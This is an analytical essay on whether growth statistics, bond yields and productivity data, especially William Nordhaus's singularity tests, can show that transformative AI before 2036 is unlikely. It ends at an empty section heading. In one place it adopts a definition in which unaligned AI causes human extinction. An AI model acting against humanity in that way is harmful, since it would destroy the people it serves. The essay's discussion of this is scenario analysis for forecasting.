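# Can Macroeconomic Evidence Show That Transformative AI Before 2036 Is Unlikely?

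## What does it mean to read the chance of transformative AI from economic data?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most people who forecast when it might arrive start from evidence about the technology, such as how fast computing power grows, what the best systems can do, and what AI researchers say in surveys. Some economists and forecasters start from economic data instead. They reason that if a change of that size were close, it should already have affected growth rates, productivity statistics or long-term bond prices. They find little sign of this and infer that transformative AI is not coming soon.

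People can draw a weaker or a stronger conclusion from economic data. The weaker one is that nobody should count on transformative AI in the next decade, and the stronger one is that the probability of it arriving before 2036 is below 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% can accept the weaker conclusion, but their estimate is more than three times the stronger conclusion's upper limit.

### Where the ten percent and the date come from

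Both numbers come from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In May 2016, when the organisation was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, he published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within twenty years, or by May 2036, which he spelled out as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By moderate robustness he meant that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the probability at 10% or more.

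Karnofsky's 10% was a lower bound, based on surveys of AI researchers, extrapolations of computing power, and long conversations with a few technical advisers about the field's open problems. He wrote that a figure below 10% had "no solid justification I can identify at this time", but allowed that somebody might find one within a year or so. He did not use macroeconomic data, so we can treat the economic argument as a candidate for the justification he could not find.

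An estimate can also fall below ten percent without any economic data. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He used only how long comparable technological ambitions have taken, how fast the inputs to AI research were growing, and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. His central estimate was about 8% by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. But Davidson deliberately ignored how good AI systems were and how fast they were improving, and took the standpoint of early 2021, so the 8% is a starting point rather than an estimate for late 2026. The economic argument has to show that growth figures and bond prices should lower a person's estimate by enough to make transformative AI before 2036 unlikely.

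### What would count as transformative

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in two ways. The first is the rough comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second, which he used for his prediction, is mostly a list of capabilities. AI would qualify, for instance, if it could do all the work of the scientists who develop some epoch-making technology without human help, or if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at about the cost of employing people.

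Economists need a definition of transformative AI that they can connect to output and prices. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from Karnofsky's rough comparison and splits it into two cases: aligned AI, which does what people want and causes world GDP to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. The 30% threshold comes from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), which uses it to define "explosive growth" and is about ten times the present rate. The world economy doubles in roughly 23 years at 3% annual growth, but at 30% it doubles in less than three and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so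 that a crash followed by a quick recovery does not count.

Others set the bar lower. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used growth of 20% to 30% a year. The economist William Nordhaus dates an "economic singularity" driven by information technology to the point where growth passes 20%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) has the loosest definition, counting any AI with "a large and sustained impact on living standards", particularly through its effects on consumption or existential risk. A lasting rise in growth from 2% to 4% might well meet that definition, so evidence that investors believe in transformative AI in this sense is rather weak evidence that they believe in 30% growth.

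Economic data bear much more directly on the growth definition than on a list of capabilities. Suppose that in 2033 a laboratory builds a system that can do most jobs for less than a human wage. Transformative AI would then have arrived by Karnofsky's list, but it would not meet the growth definition until firms had put the system to work on an enormous scale. That could take years, or a bottleneck could prevent it entirely. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate in Asterisk, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

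Suppose, for illustration, that Besiroglu and Clancy both gave a 50% chance that such AI arrives in time for any explosion to begin before 2036. Besiroglu would then give explosive growth before 2036 about a 33% chance, and Clancy 5% to 10%. Clancy could consistently accept both the economists' low number and Karnofsky's "at least 10%", because they concern different events. In a footnote, Chow and colleagues consider defining transformative AI by the tasks it can do, but they set the difference aside, arguing that AI able to do all cognitive work would plausibly speed up growth rapidly. That is reasonable if one leans towards Besiroglu's view, but for anyone closer to Clancy's, a low probability of explosive growth is weak evidence about how capable AI will be.

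The other half of the economic definition is extinction, and GDP could follow its usual path in the years before it. Any warning in economic data would have to come from prices that depend on what people believe about the future.

### Three routes from data to a forecast

The oldest method uses the national accounts, the official statistics of what a country produces, spends and earns. The forecaster works out which trends should appear in them as an economy approaches a growth explosion, then checks whether they do. Nordhaus (2017) did this for the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* and concluded that "the Singularity is not near". He tested whether the economy can shift towards the things that computers make cheap or stays dependent on labor, energy and materials that improve slowly.

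Economists measure that ability to shift by the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one good or input can replace another. Nordhaus illustrates the idea with an economy of two sectors, information and handicrafts. Suppose a household spends $50 on each, and then the price of information halves. If the elasticity is 2, the household now buys four times as much information relative to handicrafts, and information takes two thirds of the budget. If the elasticity is 0.5, the relative quantity rises by only about 40%, and information's share of the budget falls to 41% even though the household consumes more of it. If information keeps getting cheaper for decades, an elasticity above one means that it comes to dominate spending and pulls overall growth up towards its own rate. With an elasticity below one, handicrafts dominate spending instead, and overall growth falls towards the growth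 rate of handicrafts, no matter how much computers improve.

Market prices offer a second way to estimate the chance of transformative AI. Investors who buy a thirty-year bond act on some view of the next thirty years, and an economist can try to infer that view from the price. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, first in a blog post and then in a paper, that people who expect to be vastly richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. In their simplest calculation, which treats future growth as certain, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%, far above actual rates.

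The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If someone lends $100 at 5% for a year and prices rise by 3%, the $105 they get back buys only about 2% more than the $100 did, so the real rate is about 2%. Nobody can observe expected inflation directly, but the US Treasury sells bonds whose yield is already a real rate. The principal of these bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), follows the consumer price index. If a TIPS bond has a principal of $1,000 and a fixed interest rate of 2%, and prices rise by 3%, the principal becomes $1,030 and a year's interest on it is $20.60. The holder keeps pace with prices and earns 2% on top.

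*U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield was 5.12% and the yield on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) was 2.92%. The difference of 2.20 percentage points mostly reflects expected inflation, though risk premiums and thinner trading in TIPS can distort it. Real yields also move for many reasons. Ten days earlier, the inflation-protected yield was 2.63%, or 29 basis points (0.29 percentage points) lower.

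The third route is through productivity figures. AI should let people produce noticeably more per hour well before it makes the world economy grow by 30% a year, so a forecaster who sees ordinary productivity growth may conclude that even the early stage has not begun. Nordhaus noted in 2017 that productivity growth had not accelerated, and gave this as one reason why economists had not taken models of unbounded growth seriously. But ordinary productivity growth would be consistent with the first years of either of two views that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) compares. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first reorganise and make other investments that the statistics initially miss, and the measured gains come later. Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains in the near term, based on estimates of which tasks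 AI can affect.

Productivity can refer to two measures. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If a call center handles 1,000 calls in 100 staff hours one year and 1,100 in the same hours the next, its labor productivity has risen by 10%. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1%, and the stock of machines and buildings by 2%. Economists weight each input by its share of income, here two thirds for labor and one third for capital, so the inputs account for 1.3 points of growth and TFP for the other 1.7. Labor productivity rises by about 2%, slightly more than TFP, because each worker has more equipment. A boom in data center construction can raise labor productivity in the same way, even without any growth in TFP.

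### Not happening, not expected, improbable

People who use this evidence can easily confuse three claims. The first is that no growth explosion is under way now. National accounts and productivity figures can establish this fairly well, but it does not settle what happens next. In a 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson agreed that growth in the richest economies showed no sign of speeding up and had, if anything, slowed. He still concluded that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. But he put more weight on recent steady growth when predicting the near future. The steady trend therefore deserves more weight in a forecast for 2036, about nine years away, than in one for 2100, though the trend alone cannot establish how much more.

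Another claim is that investors do not expect transformative AI, which is a statement about their beliefs. Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating it and there is a great deal of money to be made. They regard market efficiency as a reasonable starting point, and the inference from what investors believe to what is likely depends on that assumption.

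The word "expect" is also imprecise, because it can describe many different probabilities. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin noted that the thirty-year real rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He said markets did not seem to be predicting another industrial revolution "with any strong degree of confidence", and he took the evidence to rule out the extreme scenario on a short horizon. But an investor could lack strong confidence in that scenario while giving it a 1% chance or a 10% chance. Andrews and Farboodi, who found that bond yields fell around the release of major AI models, concluded that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, which is also compatible with many probabilities.

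The claim that transformative AI is improbable, meaning below 10%, requires more than either of the other claims. It requires a starting probability and an estimate of how far the evidence should shift it. Statisticians express the shift as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. To take a made-up example, suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 1:4, and then learns that real interest rates are unremarkable. Suppose also that such rates would occur 80% of the time if transformative AI were not coming before 2036, and 40% of the time if it were. The likelihood ratio is then two to one against transformative AI, so the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8 and the probability falls from 20% to 11%. A forecaster who started at Davidson's 8% would end near 4%. Whether a ratio of two is roughly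 right depends on how often an economy nine years from transformative AI would look as ordinary as today's does.

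## How did William Nordhaus test for an approaching economic singularity?

A forecaster needs a model of how a growth explosion would happen to judge how ordinary the economy should look shortly before it. Nordhaus based his tests on such a model. He released a first draft of his paper in September 2015 and a revision in January 2017, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final article in 2021.

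Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nothing comparable happened to the economy as a whole, which "does not run on bits alone". Whether cheaper computing can keep raising overall growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which he considered separately for consumers and for firms.

### Consumers who switch to cheap goods

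In the 1960s the economist William Baumol drew attention to industries whose productivity hardly improves. A string quartet still needs four musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying such services, the services take up a growing share of total spending and slow overall economic growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus was interested in the reverse, which he called "growth euphoria", where spending shifts towards the goods whose productivity grows fastest and average growth rises.

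Growth euphoria has a limit, though, because total consumption grows at an average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. If productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, consumption grows by 2% a year when information makes up a fifth of spending, by 5% when it makes up half, and by at most 10%, when it makes up all spending. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus still called this a "demand-side Singularity". By 2017 he had dropped the phrase and stated that consumer demand alone cannot produce unbounded growth.

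The shift is also slow. The ratio of information's share to handicrafts' share changes each year by the gap between their productivity growth rates multiplied by the elasticity minus one. With an elasticity of 1.25 and a gap of 10 percentage points, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Computers' share of American consumption grew at close to that rate, from about 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later. But the extra 0.6 points of spending, on goods improving 10% a year faster than the rest, added only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth.

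For a broader test, Nordhaus used data on 89 categories of consumption from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the US national accounts. He compared the change in each category's relative price with the change in its share of spending. If substitution were elastic, categories that became cheaper would gain share. From 1929 to 2012 they tended to lose share instead. A 1% fall in relative price went with a 0.44% fall in share, a result that only just reached statistical significance. From 1990 to 2013 cheaper categories tended to gain share, as growth euphoria requires, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

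Among information goods, internet services rapidly gained share of spending as they became cheaper, while video and photographic equipment lost share despite becoming cheaper. Nordhaus concluded that overall shifts in spending had lowered consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. In the 2015 draft, he calculated the effect for twelve well-measured industries and found that almost all of it came from gasoline. Without gasoline, the shifts lowered growth by 0.015% a year, so the evidence against euphoria is stronger than the evidence for the cost disease.

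### Firms that use capital to make more capital

On the production side, Nordhaus used a standard growth model with one change. Firms make a single good from labor and "information capital", such as computers and software, and he folds every other slow-growing input into labor. People can consume the good or turn it into more information capital. Output (Y) depends on labor (L) and on effective capital, which is the quantity of capital (K) multiplied by its productivity (A). People save a fixed fraction s of output, a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, and labor grows at rate n. Output then grows as follows:

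growth of Y = α × (growth of A + s × Y/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n

The capital stock grows at the rate s × Y/K − δ, which is new investment minus wear, as a fraction of existing capital. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, α equals capital's share of national income, so economists can estimate it from the national accounts. Future growth depends on how α changes as effective capital grows relative to labor, which depends on how easily capital can replace labor.

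If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly one, capital's share of income, α, never changes. Growth settles at n + α/(1 − α) × growth of A, where n is the growth rate of the labor force and A is capital's productivity. With α at one third, a constant labor force and A rising by 10% a year, the economy grows at a fast but steady 5% a year indefinitely.

With an elasticity below one, extra computers are worth less and less without more people to work with them. α falls towards zero, and output eventually grows only as fast as labor, so output per person stops growing. This stagnation would be worse than any in modern American history. The model predicts it because it lets technology improve capital but not labor. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that long-run growth is possible in this case if technology also makes workers more productive.

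With an elasticity above one, α rises towards one and scarce labor stops holding the economy back. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, and the growth equation reduces to this, where h is the constant growth rate of A:

growth of Y = h + s × Y/K − δ

The ratio Y/K now grows at rate h, so the growth rate has no upper limit. Suppose h is 10%, people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and $3 of capital yields $1 of output a year. The economy initially grows by about 12% a year. Y/K doubles roughly every seven years, so growth reaches 18% after seven years, 32% after fourteen and 58% after twenty-one. Faster growth pays for more capital, which raises growth again, whereas a change in what consumers buy only moves average growth towards that of the fastest-growing sector.

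Output in this model is finite in every year, however fast it grows. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus does not distinguish such growth from a strict mathematical singularity, in which output becomes infinite on a particular date. The distinction hardly matters for his tests, because he dates the singularity to the year when growth passes 20%.

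### The simulation

The result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation, partly to make sure it was not "a possibility for distant millennia". He held labor constant, let capital's productivity rise by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%.

The wait for a singularity is long because capital's share of income responds weakly to growth in effective capital. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share rises only a fifth as fast as the ratio of effective capital to labor. If capital starts with a third of all income and effective capital grows by 15% a year (10% from better technology and 5% from investment), the ratio of the shares rises by 3% a year. At that rate, capital's share takes about 23 years to rise from a third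 to half. If effective capital grows more slowly, the singularity comes much later.

Wages also rise, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, but output grows even faster and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. This result assumes that all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. In that economy, skilled wages still rise rapidly, while unskilled wages fall along with the price of computers. He compares unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add columns of figures very quickly and whose skill lost its value once firms could buy calculating machines.

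Elsewhere in the paper, Nordhaus writes that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. This seems to conflict with his own equations, in which a unit of capital produces more output every year and should therefore earn a rising return.

### Six tests on American data

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus looked for six signs that the United States resembles the economy in his simulation. His 2015 draft had included two other signs, faster wage growth and an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods, but he found neither. Real wages across the economy grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and by 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013. The price of capital goods relative to wages fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and by 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012. In 2017 he replaced these two with a test of the elasticity and a test for productivity gains that the statistics might miss.

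Growth can explode in the model only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds one. Estimates in the earlier studies that Nordhaus reviewed ranged from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. For American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2014, he estimated 1.08 if the balance between improvements to capital and to labor stays fixed, but 0.66 if it can drift steadily over time. For information-processing equipment alone, the elasticity was 1.57 from 1929 to 2015, but 0.71 after 2000. He called the test ambiguous and said the data provided weak evidence, if any.

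Later work points to a lower elasticity. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, and it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and for two choices of method. If that is right, Nordhaus's test is negative. But a low elasticity does not rule out an explosion in every model. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labor can complement each other at any given level of automation, but machines take over more and more tasks as data and capital accumulate, and output can become unbounded in finite time. In such an economy, an elasticity measured before the automation is little help in predicting what happens after it.

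One of Nordhaus's tests was whether growth in total factor productivity is rising, as it should be if a singularity is approaching. He plotted this growth by decade from 1890 to 2014. It climbed from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. He called the result "decidedly negative". He also warned that productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to a singularity, so a positive result would have been weaker evidence than it might seem.

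Nordhaus also tested whether capital's share of national income was rising, as it should if machines are replacing labor in the way the model describes. He measured this share as all income other than employees' pay and benefits. It had risen by roughly 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by close to 0.5 points a year since 2000, so he counted the test as positive, with reservations. His measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some of the earnings of the self-employed, and other researchers had traced much of the increase to housing or measurement problems. He regarded his figures as an upper bound, and he had no evidence that computers had caused the rise.

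**Capital relative to output.** In the model, effective capital grows faster than output as long as labor still matters, so the ratio of capital to output should rise. Official capital statistics adjust for quality, so they are a fair stand-in for effective capital. This test was negative, because Nordhaus found that the ratio of private capital to business output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, by 6.4%, 5.5% and 3.9% a year over the same periods, but it was too small a share of total capital to reverse the decline, and its lead over output was shrinking.

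Nordhaus tested whether information capital was rising as a share of all capital, because it should make up nearly all capital close to a singularity. The share started low because private capital also includes houses, offices, factories and vehicles. Information-processing equipment made up 1.8% of private capital in 1960, 4.5% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2012. Intellectual property, which includes software, research and development, and entertainment, made up 2.8%, 4.6% and 6.4% in the same years. The combined share rose from 4.6% to 10.1% in 52 years, so Nordhaus counted the test as positive. However, computers alone had a smaller share in 2012 than in 1990.

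Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued that official statistics were missing a surge in productivity from apps and digital devices. Nordhaus looked for signs of the surge in industries that use information technology. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, for example, the airline seems to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured total factor productivity jumps. If the problem were large, productivity should have accelerated in many of these industries, but figures for 1987 to 2014 showed no such pattern. Total factor productivity grew by 7.6% a year in computer and electronics manufacturing, but the next highest rate was only 2.7%, in air transport. Nordhaus recorded the test as negative.

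That method cannot detect gains that go directly to consumers, so Nordhaus estimated their possible size separately. Consumer purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. Even if the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, he wrote, they would understate growth in the whole economy by only 0.025% a year. The 2015 and 2017 drafts both give this figure, but it is ten times too small, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. An error of a quarter of a point would matter in explaining why productivity slowed, when total factor productivity was growing by only 1.0% a year, but it would not hide an economy approaching 20% growth.

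### How slow trends became a date

Nordhaus could extrapolate a trend only from the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives 80% of income, so he estimated when the United States would reach that share. Capital's share was around 40% and, by his highest estimate, rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, the remaining 40 points would take about 85 years, until roughly 2100.

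Nordhaus put the uncertainty from the choice of sample period at 20 years either way. The uncertainty is larger, because at the rate of 0.2 points a year that he measured from 1990 onwards, covering the same distance would take 200 years. He also extended the trend in a straight line, although growth in his model accelerates. He called projections of this kind "a primitive exercise".

For information capital, he extrapolated the 1960–2012 growth rate and found that its share of all capital would not reach 80% within a century. The combined figures above imply a wait of nearly 140 years. This second date is less well supported than the first because the 80% threshold comes from the simulation, where it refers to capital's share of national income. Nothing in the model shows that growth passes 20% when information capital reaches 80% of the capital stock.

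### A tentative conclusion

Nordhaus reported that, in the 2017 results, four tests were negative or ambiguous and the economy had "barely" passed two others. He thought growth of 20% a year was probably a century or more away. He argued that computers could bring about a singularity only if AI covered all human activities, including caring for patients and reading bedtime stories to children. He doubted that anyone could settle in advance whether it would, so he preferred to watch the data.

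The published article reached the same conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, summarises it as placing 20% growth at least 100 years away. The article's introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion "tentative".

Some of Nordhaus's evidence was already years old when it was published in 2021. In his *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the productivity files date from August and September 2019, but the capital stock and consumption files date from June 2014. The published results on the capital-output ratio and information capital therefore probably describe the American economy of about 2012.

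From the first draft onwards, Nordhaus intended other people to update the tests, and he invited anyone worried about a singularity to keep applying them. He hoped they would provide a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily. He wrote that the point at which nearly all income goes to capital was far off and would "flash sufficient warning signals" for people to prepare.

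Nordhaus gave dates but no probabilities, and readers have supplied very different ones. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant took the tests to mean that he probably put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at no more than 10%. Another accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but thought such economic arguments would probably lower the chance of one by 2100 only to somewhere below 50%, with a meaningful chance of it happening soon.

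## Would such tests give warning ten years ahead?

Nordhaus expected his tests to warn people of a singularity long before it arrived. Whether they would depends on their statistical power, the chance that a test detects something that is really there. Suppose transformative AI will arrive in 2035. If the American economy would then almost certainly be growing unusually fast by 2026, its ordinary growth is strong evidence against that date. If the economy would probably look much as it does today, ordinary figures are only weak evidence. Different growth models imply different answers.

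### Decades of notice in Nordhaus's model

The tests have a great deal of power in Nordhaus's own model. As before, the simulation assumes 20% saving, 5% wear and $3 of capital for each $1 of annual output. If capital starts with a third of all income, growth begins near 4% a year and passes 10% after about 33 years, 20% after 53 and 30% after 62.

Ten years before growth reaches 30%, this economy is already growing by nearly 20% a year, and the owners of capital receive about three quarters of its income. Both would be obvious without a statistical test. An economy that grows by 2% or 3% a year cannot be on this path with an explosion due in 2035.

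One objection to Nordhaus's date of 2100 is that he drew a straight line through a process that accelerates. The same simulation can be used to estimate the size of that error. After ten years, capital's share has reached 39% and has been rising by a little under 0.6 percentage points a year. A straight line from there reaches 80% after about 72 years, while the simulated economy gets there in about 47. The line therefore overstates the wait by half, and a similar correction to Nordhaus's 85 years would bring his date forward to the 2070s. A straight line through the growth rate would be far less accurate, putting growth of 20% about 120 years away when the simulated economy reaches it in 43. The best defense of Nordhaus is that he extrapolated the series that climbs almost steadily in his model, but this defense depends on the model being right.

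The economist Robin Hanson discussed an early version of the paper in *Failed Singularity Model*. By his count, four of the six predictions failed because the trends ran in the opposite direction. He also noted that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below one, which rules out an explosion in Nordhaus's model. Hanson did not infer that every kind of singularity is far off. He called Nordhaus's model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete one that fits the data better.

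Hanson's reading seems logically right to me, whatever one thinks of the forecast, because an economy that does not resemble the model may be far from an explosion or approaching one by another route.

### Models in which the signs come late

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes one such route. Production in their model consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, so the tasks that machines cannot do limit total output. Each year firms automate a constant fraction of the tasks that people still perform. Automation raises capital's share of income, but it also makes automated goods cheaper, which lowers their share of spending. In one simulation these two effects balance, so growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share levels off at around a third, even as automation approaches 100% of tasks.

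When the elasticity is 0.5, capital's share of income settles at the growth rate plus the depreciation rate, divided by the saving rate. With 2% growth, 5% depreciation and 20% saving, that is 7/20, or 35%. Labor still earns the other 65% when people perform only a very small fraction of the tasks, because those tasks are essential.

Now suppose that firms automate the last tasks all at once. Labor no longer limits production, and output becomes proportional to capital, as it eventually does in Nordhaus's model. In the example, output per unit of capital jumps from 0.35 to 1, so production almost triples. Production then grows by 15% a year (20% saving minus 5% wear) even if the machines never improve, and its growth accelerates without limit if they do. Before the jump, growth, capital's share and the ratio of capital to output were flat, so Nordhaus's tests on those series would have given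 no warning. Real firms could not rearrange all their capital overnight, so the transition would take years, but still much less time than the decades in Nordhaus's simulation.

In another of the chapter's simulations, capital's share stays constant for 150 years while growth speeds up, so the growth figures would give a warning but the income shares would not. A third alternates thirty-year periods of automation with thirty-year pauses, and produces a stretch of slow growth with a high capital share, much like the recent United States. This partly meets Hanson's request for a better-fitting model, although Aghion and colleagues call the resemblance superficial and chose the timing of the pauses themselves.

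Automated research can produce a faster explosion, because better technology then speeds up the search for still better technology. In the simplest version, technology (A) improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ measures how far existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite on a definite date, and its growth rate at any earlier time is 1 divided by φ times the years remaining. With φ equal to one, growth is 2% fifty years before that date and 30% a little over three years before it. Ten years before growth reaches 30%, it is already 7.5%. So even this explosion gives plenty of notice if the feedback has been running through the whole economy all along. Warning is short when the feedback starts late, or starts in a corner of the economy too small to affect the totals.

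*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models that case. In its model economy, progress in each of several research sectors makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. On that schedule, laboratories could finish automating software research in 2029, three years after the period covered by the 2026 national accounts, and the singularity would still arrive by 2035.

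There are good reasons to doubt that events would move so fast. Good ideas may become harder to find, which would put φ at or below zero, and even a more intelligent researcher can't find ideas that don't exist. Some essential processes, such as generating electricity in power plants, also run into physical limits. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth. These are reasons to think an explosion is unlikely, but they would be just as strong without Nordhaus's tests.

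The tests mainly rule out gradual routes to transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI before 2036 a 20% chance, and three quarters of that probability comes from sudden routes that would leave the 2026 data looking ordinary. Ordinary data are then 75% likely if transformative AI is coming and, we assume, certain if it is not. The likelihood ratio is only four to three against transformative AI, so the forecaster's probability falls from 20% to about 16%.

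### The scoreboard in 2026

Nordhaus's test of capital's share is still positive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of output in American businesses outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That leaves 46.2% for everything else, compared with the roughly 40% from which Nordhaus extrapolated, although the two measures differ somewhat. At his fastest rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would take another 72 years to reach 80%, so the projected date is still close to 2100.

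AI is a poor explanation for most of the decline in labor's share, because much of it happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, when businesses used little AI. Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies. Depreciation matters too, because the bureau counts it as part of output. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a business that relies on them must set aside more of its income to replace them, and labor's share falls even if the owners are no better off.

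The test of capital relative to output was negative because private capital grew more slowly than business output in the decade after 2012. It is probably still negative. Data center construction is now pushing the ratio up, but a rise would be ambiguous, because a construction boom with disappointing returns would also raise it.

The other positive test, information capital, is also still positive. American businesses spent about 4% of GDP on information-processing equipment and software in the first half of 2025, partly because of AI and partly because of a much older move towards software and cloud computing. This spending has a small effect on the total stock of private capital, which is worth roughly two and a half years of GDP. Even if firms spent an extra 2% of GDP on computing equipment every year for three years, and none of it wore out, the equipment's share of private capital would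 rise by only a little over two percentage points and remain far below 80%.

### Why faster AI research barely shows in GDP

Each sector contributes to overall growth in proportion to its size, so even a large change in a small sector barely moves the total. If a sector makes up 0.5% of output and its growth doubles from 20% to 40% a year, overall growth rises by 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary revisions to GDP are often larger than that.

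Faster progress in research is even harder to see in output statistics, because statisticians generally value the research and software a company produces for its own use at what they cost. If a laboratory's researchers make twice as much progress on the same budget, measured output does not change until the results reach customers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has looked for such an acceleration directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On a combined index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence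 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

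A doubling is far short of the fully automated research in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. In Aghion and colleagues' model, when ideas get harder to find, a single step up in automation makes researchers more productive but does not permanently raise growth unless automation continues. Still, a doubling is about what one would expect early in a research feedback loop, and it happened while the national accounts looked ordinary.

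AI sales would show up sooner than research, and they can go from negligible to conspicuous very quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A sector that started at 0.04% of GDP and grew 4.7-fold every year would add 0.15 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, too little to notice, then 0.7 points in the second and more than three in the third.

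Revenue overstates AI's contribution to GDP, because AI companies pay much of it to suppliers and their customers may cut other spending. No sector could keep up such growth for long without finding enormous new uses for its product. But if the AI sector did find them, GDP data would provide perhaps two years' warning.

### Curves that predicted an explosion

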